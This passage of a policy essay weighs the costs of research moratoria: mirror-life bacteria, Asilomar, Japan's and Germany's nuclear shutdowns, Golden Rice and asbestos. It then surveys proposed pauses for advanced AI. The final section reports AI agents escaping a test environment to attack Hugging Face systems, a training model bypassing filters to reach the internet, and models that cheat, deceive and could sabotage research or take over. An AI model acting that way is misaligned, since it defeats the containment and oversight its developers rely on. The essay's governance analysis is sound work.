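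The warning carried weight partly because of who signed it. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the 38 scientists included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and a 299-page technical report supported their warning. Some of the scientists had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most were sceptical of the danger at first.

Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least a decade away. Glickstein and colleagues estimated ten to thirty years in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (November 2026). Because nobody can make mirror bacteria yet, scientists give up little by observing the moratorium. Mirror molecules are useful, for instance as drugs that last longer in the body, but chemists can make them without mirror bacteria. The limits proposed in the warning therefore covered only projects to make a mirror organism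 and a few late steps towards one, such as making a complete mirror genome. They did not cover research on mirror molecules or most work on synthetic cells.

In 2025, at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement, quoted by Think Global Health, that mirror life should not exist "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". Scientists can safely do part of that research by testing how immune systems react to mirror molecules, but they would have to make a mirror bacterium to find out how it would fare in a forest. The condition may therefore prove impossible to meet in full. That would be a small loss, because mirror bacteria offer so little benefit.

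Institutions have responded unusually quickly for a technology that doesn't exist:

- The Institut Pasteur hosted the first of a series of international conferences in June 2025, where the chair of its ethics committee said that nobody should pursue the research.
- According to ECOticias, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not pay for work towards mirror organisms.
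- Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct for scientists and funders, with regulation of the key enabling technologies to follow.
- The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, called in 2026 for a global forum to define "red lines" well before the technology becomes feasible.
- The US policy of July 2026 counts the creation of mirror organisms among the experiments that federal agencies may not fund.

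Huxiu adds that no government had yet passed a law against it.

Most of the remaining argument is about where research should stop. A ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins, and nobody has yet built a mirror version. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records that one participant at a US workshop in September 2025 suggested a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Others see it as a useful tool that is still far from a living cell. In BBC Science Focus's *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, Sebastian Oehm, a co-author of the 2024 warning, says the line should not be drawn just short of disaster, because then even a small breach would put the world at risk.

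The biochemist David Perrin doubts that the danger is so great. He told BBC Science Focus that mirror fragments of protein have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria, and that chemists could make mirror versions of other antibiotics. He expects drug-resistant natural pathogens to be far more dangerous. Speakers at the National Academies workshop also said that significant evidence for judging the threat is missing. These doubts are a good reason to do the immune experiments soon, but a weak reason to build the organism, because the error may be irreversible if Perrin is wrong.

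A speed limit would work as badly for mirror bacteria as for the soil bacterium. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) expect few reliable early warnings and point out that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to work with China on shared restraint and to renounce mirror life publicly, even if it suspects others of pursuing it.

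### Why people mostly complied

| | Who could carry on regardless | Commercial pressure | What ends the stop | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Few laboratories, mostly dependent on the NIH | Slight | A conference, then safety rules | None |
| Enhanced pathogens, 2014 | Private and foreign laboratories | Slight | A system for reviewing proposals | Disputed |
| Heritable editing, 2015 | Many laboratories and fertility clinics | Slight at first, now growing | Evidence of safety and broad agreement | One, revealed in 2018 |
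| Mirror life, 2024 | Nobody yet | Slight | Convincing evidence of safety | None possible yet |

The scientists who had to stop in 1974 were a small group who read the same journals and went to the same meetings. Most depended on one funder, which could cut off their money. Few could get rich by ignoring the pause. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, so the same request two years later might have met more resistance. The scientists could also see roughly what their colleagues were doing, because they got credit only for what they published.

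Scientists have good reason to reveal a breakthrough once they have made it, but they can hide the work until then, as He Jiankui did. His colleagues learned of his experiment only after the gene-edited children had been born, when it was too late to stop him, though he could still be punished.

The harm from one breach of a moratorium depends on the technology. He Jiankui's experiment wronged the families involved, but it did not make anyone else's children less safe, and nearly every other scientist kept complying. By most standards that moratorium has worked rather well. With mirror bacteria, as with the soil bacterium, near-universal compliance is not enough, because mirror bacteria might spread from a single laboratory and could cause a catastrophe.

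The conditions for ending a pause also mattered. The Berg letter set a condition that a conference could plausibly meet within a year, so researchers who disliked the moratorium could expect it to end soon. The 2015 summit set a condition of broad agreement in society, and ten years later its supporters were asking for another ten years. Such open-ended conditions are easiest to accept when few people want the technology.

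These pauses in biology therefore provide limited evidence about a fifty-year delay of something valuable. The only pause that everyone demonstrably kept lasted seven months. The longer ones covered work that few people needed or that nobody could do. None withheld a product that millions of people were waiting for, as the soil company's delay would.

### Did Asilomar succeed?

The moratorium's admirers have a strong case. Biologists noticed a possible danger in their own work, stopped voluntarily, and then wrote rules that let the research continue. The National Library of Medicine credits the guidelines with avoiding potential problems while leaving scientists as free as possible, and says the moratorium slowed progress only briefly. American legislators proposed legal controls in the 1970s, but none became law. Berg later suggested that the technology's success may owe much to this early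 caution, partly because it calmed the public.

Critics reply that the meeting was narrow. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, describes guidelines for containing organisms physically and biologically, and says the event's broader implications remain controversial. The organisers left out deliberate misuse, such as biological weapons, and the ethics of altering human genes. Containment was the part of the problem that biologists knew how to solve. Omitting the other topics made agreement possible in four days, but it postponed the questions that gain-of-function research and He Jiankui's work later raised.

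The participants were insiders, too. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls them "an elite group". Most were scientists deciding whether scientists like themselves could resume their experiments, and people who lived near the laboratories had no vote. This is a fair complaint about legitimacy, but self-interest is a less persuasive explanation of the outcome, because the guidelines turned out to be stricter than the danger required. The warning about mirror life also came from insiders, some of whom would have to give up a long-held ambition to heed it.

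A third criticism is that the precautions were unnecessary. Recombinant DNA turned out to be about as safe as many scientists had expected, so the moratorium and the expensive laboratories protected people from very little. But nobody had that evidence in 1974. Buying home insurance at a reasonable price is sensible even if the house never burns down, and a seven-month pause was likewise a modest precaution against an unknown risk of spreading cancer genes through bacteria that live in people. The stricter rules that followed became harder to defend with each year they stayed in place after the evidence had become reassuring.

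### Judging a pause by a disaster that did not happen

No recombinant microbe has caused an epidemic. This could be because the moratorium prevented one, because the research was safe all along, or because it was dangerous and biologists were lucky.

The absence of a disaster after a pause is only weak evidence that the pause worked. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a line of research has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that dangerous research has a 50% chance of causing a disaster within ten years if nobody restrains it. Ten years would then pass without a disaster 95% of the time with a useless pause and 100% of the time with a perfect one. Someone who initially thought the pause was equally likely to be perfect or useless should therefore raise the chance that it was perfect from 50% to only about 51% after ten years without a disaster. If a disaster was less likely to begin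 with, its absence is even weaker evidence.

The record doesn't give critics of a pause much support either. If the pause worked, ten years would pass without a disaster whether or not the research was dangerous, so the chance that it is dangerous remains 10%. The best evidence comes after people relax the restrictions. Each unrestrained decade without a disaster makes danger less likely, and after five of them the chance in this example falls below 0.4%. Biologists became confident about recombinant DNA in a similar way, by doing more of it under progressively looser rules. Nobody can safely collect that kind of evidence about a technology whose first failure could be irreversible.

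A disaster does not always show whether precautions were too weak. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and Huxiu describes a continuing dispute over whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals. If it came from animals, the pandemic doesn't help show whether the 2014 funding pause was too weak. And if a technology killed everyone, nobody would be left to record that the precautions had failed, so the only records people can consult are from cases in which humanity survived.

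Looking at what a pause changed is more useful than looking at whether an accident followed. At Asilomar, biologists adopted weakened bacteria that they might otherwise not have used. The suspended tuberculosis projects are a measurable loss, and researchers could check whether suspending them made any laboratory safer. A decade without a mirror-life accident will not show that a pause worked, because nobody could have built the organism in that time anyway. But *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that some of the scientists behind the 2024 warning had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and that they do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. BBC Science Focus reports that the European Union, the United States and China had funded mirror-life projects as recently as 2019.

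## What have past restrictions cost, and what has acting too late cost?

The pauses in laboratory biology held back little that people were already using or waiting for. Restrictions on nuclear power and genetically modified crops held back much more, and economists have tried to count the deaths that resulted. Every such count depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the restrictions. When governments ignore a warning that turns out to be right, measuring the harm likewise depends on an estimate of what would have happened if they had acted on it.

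### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

Japan's nuclear reactors supplied more than a quarter of its electricity before a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. By May 2012 the country had shut down all its other reactors too. Two ran again for about a year, but lasting restarts began only in August 2015, under new safety standards. The shutdown was therefore a moratorium with a condition that power companies could meet.

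In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) studied how Japan's nuclear shutdown after the Fukushima accident affected people's health. Power companies replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose by up to 38% in some regions. People then used less electricity, including for heating. Because prices rose more in some regions than in others, the economists could compare how deaths on very cold days changed in each. They measured the effect against a Japan with the same weather but no price rise.

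They attribute about 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices in 21 large cities, which hold 28% of the population. The national total would be about 4,500 if the rest of the country responded the same way, which is a large assumption because people outside the cities differ in age and in how they heat their homes.

Neidell and colleagues conclude that the shutdown killed more people than the Fukushima accident, after which the evacuation led to 1,232 deaths. Closing the other reactors could save lives only by preventing further accidents. On these figures, to save as many lives as it took, the shutdown would have had to prevent nearly four more accidents like Fukushima within four years, which is very unlikely. The case for it was stronger if the next accident could have been far worse, and in 2011 officials had feared having to evacuate Tokyo.

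The government also urged people to save electricity and set different targets for different regions. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) used those differences to show that the campaigns raised mortality, especially on extremely hot days, because people used less air conditioning. It found that incentives other than money explain most of the fall in electricity use. This casts some doubt on how many deaths were due to prices, but the campaigns were also a response to the loss of nuclear power. The government could have avoided some of these deaths without restarting a reactor, for instance by paying old people's electricity bills and telling them to keep the air conditioning on.

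### Germany's phase-out

Germany responded to Fukushima by closing eight of its 17 reactors in 2011, and it closed the last three in 2023. It was rejecting nuclear power rather than delaying it, because no evidence of safety would have ended the policy.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly power plant records and machine learning to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power. The economists estimate the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution. They calculated those deaths from the increase in pollution, whereas the Japanese studies started from recorded deaths.

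In a 2020 working paper, Jarvis and colleagues had put the cost higher, at about $12 billion a year, including the cost of roughly 1,100 deaths. For comparison, the International Agency for Research on Cancer predicted in 2006 that the Chernobyl accident would eventually cause about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe. If the phase-out killed 1,100 people a year, it would have to prevent an accident of that size about every 15 years to save lives on balance. If it killed half as many, it would have to prevent one about every 29 years. This comparison leaves out the land and homes that an accident makes unusable. Jarvis and colleagues include such costs and still conclude that policymakers would have to overestimate the danger considerably to think the phase-out worthwhile.

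The result depends on what replaced the reactors. If Germany had closed its coal plants first, it would have avoided most of these deaths. The estimate is too high if the phase-out led Germans to build wind and solar farms sooner.

### Golden Rice

Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. In 1999 scientists produced a prototype of Golden Rice, a genetically modified rice containing beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated what India lost by not growing it.

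They compared India's actual history with one in which it introduced the rice in 2002. They used a pessimistic forecast in which the rice would save about 204,000 years of healthy life annually, or 9% of what India loses to the deficiency. A ten-year delay would then mean 2.04 million healthy years lost, or 1.42 million after discounting later years at 3% a year. Farmers would have adopted the rice gradually, so part of this loss comes after the ten years end.

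They also used Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value to estimate how bad the feared harm would have to be to justify waiting. They assumed the government expected to wait ten years for an answer, with an even chance that its fears would prove unfounded. Waiting then made sense only if the government put the harm from introducing the rice at $1.7 billion or more, about 85 times what introducing it would cost. At their value of $500 for a healthy year of life, that equals 3.4 million healthy years. Since they allow the government's fears to include losing votes, the figure measures the strength of the opposition, not the danger of the rice.

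In this model, a feared harm counts more against approval when people expect to learn the truth soon. Opponents therefore gain most by raising new worries just before a decision, which may be one reason short delays turn into long ones.

The weakest part of the estimate is the date. Critics, including the anthropologist Glenn Stone, pointed out that the rice was still not ready for farmers more than a decade later. The first version contained about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and later versions reached 35. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute reported that a version it had tested in Philippine fields yielded less than the varieties farmers already grew.

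Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) reply in *Golden Rice* that regulation caused much of the technical trouble. The new genes may land in a different place each time scientists insert them, and regulators assess each insertion separately. These assessments were so expensive that developers committed to one insertion and crossed it into local varieties over many generations. Without that expense, they could have tried many insertions at once and kept the best.

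This explains well why breeding was slow, but it doesn't show that Indian farmers could have planted a useful rice in 2002. For each year after 2002 that they would have had to wait anyway, the undiscounted loss falls by about 204,000 healthy years. If the rice could have been ready in 2007, the restriction still caused a large loss, about one million healthy years by 2012.

The Philippines came closer to growing Golden Rice. The government approved commercial planting in July 2021, but the Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024, according to PhilRice, the state institute that developed the local variety. Bautista reported in the *Philippine Daily Inquirer* that the judges cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the effects of Golden Rice and of an eggplant modified to resist insects. The same phrase appears in the Rio Declaration, which holds that uncertainty does not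 excuse inaction. Greenpeace, one of the groups that brought the case, says the order lasts until safety is proven and the developers have met all legal requirements. If proof means full certainty, the order is in effect a permanent ban.

PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the order was still in force while the court reviewed the case, and that government projects to support the two crops had stopped. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (June 2026) mentions "Supreme Court rulings" on Golden Rice, but these were probably the Court of Appeals' rulings.

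Filipino farmers grow modified maize on 741,000 hectares. In May 2026 the government approved another modified rice, with extra iron and zinc, according to ISAAA's *Philippines Approves Commercial Propagation of High Iron and Zinc Rice* (2026). MASIPAG, a farmers' network that also brought the Golden Rice case, wants that approval suspended. It told Davao Today that malnutrition comes from poverty and needs social remedies. It may be right about the cause, but children who lack vitamin A now need it before poverty ends. Delay probably causes fewer deaths in the Philippines than in India, because the Philippines has already reduced the deficiency by other means.

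### Warnings that governments ignored

*Late lessons from early warnings* is the best-known collection of cases of acting too late. The European Environment Agency published it in two volumes, in 2001 and 2013. The first contains 14 histories of hazards, from overfishing to mad cow disease, and in most of them governments acted long after somebody had given them good reason to.

Asbestos is the clearest case of acting too late. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that its sharp dust was harming workers. By 1930 a government study had found lung disease in most of the long-serving workers it examined, and Britain introduced dust controls the next year. Around 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that is nearly always fatal. Britain did not ban the last kind of asbestos until 1999.

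The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. *Late lessons* cites a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, when the link with mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have avoided about 34,000 victims and €19 billion in building and compensation costs.

A short precautionary delay on asbestos in 1898 would have achieved little. Mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure, so a five-year pause with no follow-up would have produced reassuring but worthless evidence. Strictly limiting use and having doctors monitor exposed workers for life could have revealed the danger with far less harm.

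Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses grew. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to cut production. Only 13 years passed between the warning and the agreement, but CFCs last for decades, and UN scientists expect the Antarctic ozone to recover fully only around 2066.

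### How often are alarms false?

For the second volume of *Late lessons*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They agreed that only four were: a feared swine flu epidemic in the United States in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. In most of the others, they judged that the danger was real, that scientists were still arguing about it or that the alarm had never led to regulation.

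The 88 cases do not show that only about 5% of alarms are false, because they were a list of accusations, not a sample of all alarms, and the unresolved ones did not count as false. A case can stay unresolved indefinitely even if the restricted thing is harmless. The count also leaves out overreactions to real dangers. Germany's nuclear phase-out, for example, probably killed more people than it saved, but it was not a response to a false alarm because the danger of nuclear accidents is real.

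Critics have a similar doubt about the histories in the first volume. The editors chose hazards that had already proved serious, then looked back for the earliest warning. Deane's report stands out today because she was right. A historian would need to examine every equally strong warning from the 1890s, including those that proved wrong, to find out whether governments should act on such warnings.

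In *But Is It True?* (1995), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky reviewed a series of American health and environmental scares and judged most of them false, unproven or greatly exaggerated. But he chose which scares to review, and a different selection could give a different impression. *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), by Jonathan Wiener and colleagues, describes a fairer method: drawing 100 risks at random from a list of nearly 3,000. They used it to compare how strict Europe and the United States were, so it doesn't show how many alarms were false, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

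*Late lessons* remains good evidence for the narrower claim that governments can ignore strong evidence for decades when an industry profits from a product. Britain introduced asbestos dust controls in 1931 but did not fully ban asbestos for another 68 years, a delay that is hard to defend even if most alarms are false.

### Comparing the two errors

Dividing each toll by the length of the error and the size of the population gives a rough comparison.

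| Error | Estimated toll per year of error | Per million inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's reactor shutdown (national extrapolation) | 1,100 deaths | 9 |
| Germany's phase-out (2020 estimate) | 1,100 deaths | 14 |
| India without Golden Rice | 204,000 healthy years of life | 175 healthy years, about as many as three infants lose by dying |
| Dutch asbestos ban, 28 years late | 1,200 victims | 85 |

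By this measure, acting late on asbestos did six to nine times as much harm as restricting nuclear power. But asbestos was one of the worst industrial hazards of the century, so it is an extreme example of the harm from acting too late.

False alarms and overreactions usually cause steady harm that nobody counts. Neidell and colleagues say that the deaths from higher electricity prices go "largely unnoticed", because no doctor can tell which patient would have lived if heating had been cheaper. Mesothelioma patients know that asbestos made them ill, and many have sued. Once the disease appears, regulators therefore hear much more from the victims of a missed alarm than from those of a false one. Before then, regulators can face more pressure from industry, because asbestos companies had customers and employees to speak for them while the future patients still felt well.

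Mistaken restrictions and late action both do permanent harm to individuals. Wesseler and Zilberman class 74% of Golden Rice's health benefits as irreversible because they come from preventing death and blindness. But the harm from a restriction can be easier to stop once people recognise the mistake. A government can approve a crop within months, and most of the harm from withholding it stops growing once farmers plant it, whereas asbestos keeps killing people for decades after a ban. Restrictions can also become hard to undo, however, as when a country dismantles its reactors.

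These differences affect how many false alarms are worth tolerating. If *F* is the harm from a needless restriction and *M* is the net harm from failing to restrict something dangerous, an effective restriction is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is true exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If *M* is nine times *F*, the threshold is 10%, so a government could sensibly act on alarms that are false almost nine times out of ten. If the two harms are equal, the alarm has to be more likely true than false to justify a restriction.

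### Harms that would be global and final

None of these disasters came close to ending civilisation. The destruction of the ozone layer might have come closest to being a global disaster. In 2009 the NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year, and two thirds of that world's ozone was gone by 2065.

People were also lucky in their choice of chemicals. Paul Crutzen pointed out in his 1995 Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. He thought that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, a catastrophic ozone hole would have appeared everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists understood the cause.

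The record shows that restrictions can kill people, that the toll depends heavily on what replaces the restricted technology, and that governments are often slow to act against a profitable product. There is no obvious reason why any of this would change if the danger were larger. But the record doesn't provide a probability for a kind of disaster that has never happened. The share of past alarms that proved false would be a poor substitute, even if that share were known. In the formula above, a final catastrophe makes *M* enormous, so the decision depends almost entirely on the missing probability.

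Late action on asbestos and CFCs at least kept the harm from growing further. Late action would be useless after a catastrophe that allowed no recovery, so the warning would have to come from theory or from small, safe tests, as the ozone warning did. Early warnings about ozone were only partly reliable. In 1971 the chemist Harold Johnston calculated that the exhaust from 500 supersonic airliners might destroy about half of the ozone layer, but later estimates were much lower. In 1974 Molina and Rowland correctly warned that CFCs threatened the ozone layer, but neither they nor anyone else predicted the hole over Antarctica.

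## How long are the delays proposed for advanced AI?

The delays proposed for advanced AI range from 14 days to a treaty with no end date. Most are a response to the growing share of AI development that AI systems now do themselves. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. "Pacing" has since become the usual word for slowing AI without stopping it, though Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what it would mean in practice.

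### Days and weeks: OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has paused work on its strongest models at least twice. Axios described the pause of August 2026 as a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post of 18 August, gives two reasons for it. During a test of hacking ability, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up that nobody had told them to attack. Early tests also suggested that a coming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's safety rules class as "Critical". The dates are a little uncertain, because *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin 2026) had already reported a pause on 7 August, and *OpenAI pauses training of latest models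 after agents probed US government sites* (Condon 2026) puts the first halt in July.

The September pause is better documented. On 20 September, a model in training that was supposed to be searching a stored copy of the web found a gap in the company's filters and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026), OpenAI stopped that training run and later halted all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The wider halt began around 25 September and was to last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and attacked its own system to look for others. It ended on 1 October.

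This pause could be short because the condition for ending it was narrow. Engineers can check whether they have closed a gap in a filter, much as the biologists of 1974 could expect to hold a conference within a year. But they learn little from a repaired filter about how a much stronger model would behave. OpenAI told Condon that it expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supported pacing through joint action by companies and governments, and promised concrete proposals "soon".

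### Weeks and months: Anthropic's waiting periods

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a slowdown that does not depend on an accident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Amodei (2026) says one is needed because AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and because the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

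Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, but does not want training to stop. He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators.

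Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or significantly deceive anyone. Studying them to make later models safe would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do cheat, deceive and hack, so researchers could learn a great deal from an extra year with them. This is a good argument that extra time is more useful now than it was in 2023. However, it can't be used to decide when to pause, because researchers will probably learn even more from next year's models. The case for slowing down now also depends on his other claim, that the danger is close.

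Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but says that developers must slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the reasons were better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and better alignment (how reliably the model pursues the goals its developers intend). No incident prompted the delay. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if progress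 by January is unsatisfactory, and that the company has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve.

Anthropic has also made a new commitment to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Researchers can still use the previous model during that time. Amodei calls this an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that the wait may get longer. He suggests a legal waiting period for the whole industry of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen substantially.

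The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei wants in federal law. Companies would also have to assess risks, submit to testing by the government or licensed outsiders, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also regulate the pace of frontier AI development more generally. The government could block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

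### How much time a waiting period buys

A 60-day wait applies to each new model, so the delays accumulate, but research continues during each wait with a model that is only slightly worse. The total delay to superintelligence can therefore differ from 60 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the net effect on three milestones.

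| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Both sets of estimates come from models built by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges. His figures for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. He estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

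Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a higher figure, 84 days in total, but is still appalled. He supposes that six more generations of models separate today's AI from one that nobody can stop, that each involves a 14-day wait, and that no progress happens during the waits. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50, but now thinks that slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

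These delays all fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by 2.1 days for each day of waiting. At that rate, gaining a year would take a wait of nearly six months. It would probably take longer, because the gain per day was smaller for the 60-day wait than for the 14-day wait (2.6 days). Amodei's proposed agency could in principle impose a wait that long, but 60 to 90 days would not achieve his goal.

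### About a year: caps, floors and lags

The AI Futures Project has proposed tighter limits. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options in August, which the US government could apply more or less in order of difficulty. They recommend choosing either the compute floors or the research lag, not both. ("Compute" is the chips and electricity that AI companies run on.)

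- **Temporary pause.** Companies stop improving their best models, including those they use only internally. One way to enforce this is to make them spend all their compute on serving customers. The pause is a stopgap until rules exist under which training can resume.
- **Compute floors.** Companies spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research, for example, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. They publish nearly everything the safety compute produces, so that they gain little by hiding other work there. The government adjusts the floors as it measures how fast AI is improving.
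- **Research lag.** Companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. Besides slowing progress, this postpones the date at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own goals.
- **Monthly risk cap.** Independent assessors judge how dangerous each company's activities are, and the law keeps the risk below, say, 1% a month.

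Lifland and colleagues think the risk cap would be the best option if officials ran it well, since companies could move faster whenever they had good evidence of safety. But the cap depends more on judgment than the other options do. It also allows substantial risk, because a company that stayed exactly at the limit of 1% a month for two years would run a 21% risk of existential catastrophe. Gan, whose simulations of risk ceilings appeared above, tests versions of all four options.

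By November, members of the project favoured a limit on research compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a company that spends 64% of its compute on making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean would cap that share at 15% and have auditors check it. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the rapid phase of self-improvement by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should spend the year negotiating something that lasts longer. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine the cap, which slows research immediately, with a deployment lag, which has more effect later.

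*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a California bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December. From April 2027, the bill would limit the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier research, and it would make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. During the wait, they could still test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. The bill covers companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one very large model.

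These limits work whether or not anyone can prove a model safe. A popular alternative requires each company to make a "safety case", an argument that its model will not cause harm or escape human control, and to stop if outside auditors are not convinced. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments, under heavy pressure to say yes, and could end up approving dangerous work. He adds that a company that waits until it reaches the point of danger before slowing down may be unable to stop in time. A strict auditor could avoid approving dangerous work by always refusing, but the safety case requirement would then become an indefinite ban that nobody had voted for.

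### Twenty years, or no end date

Other proposals would prohibit superintelligence until some condition is met. The best known is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. The statement responds to leading companies' declared aim of building superintelligence within about a decade. It calls for a prohibition on developing such a system until a broad consensus of scientists expects developers to do so safely and keep the system under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. It sets no date for lifting the prohibition and would not restrict ordinary AI tools.

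The conditions in the statement on superintelligence closely resemble those of the 2015 summit on heritable genome editing, and could prove just as open-ended. The statement does not say how large a majority of scientists counts as a consensus or who would declare one, so opponents of superintelligence could indefinitely dispute whether scientists had reached it. A world vote, or a vote in each national parliament, would at least be a condition that could be met.

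In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have put forward a bill for an open-ended halt, which has not become law. ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, also calls for an international prohibition on superintelligence. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, set out measures meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for about 20 years. Meanwhile, governments would set up international institutions, and scientists would develop a theory of intelligence good enough to predict what a system could do before anyone built it. The 20-year figure was an estimate of how long the safeguards would hold, so the plan did not commit anyone to building superintelligence afterwards.

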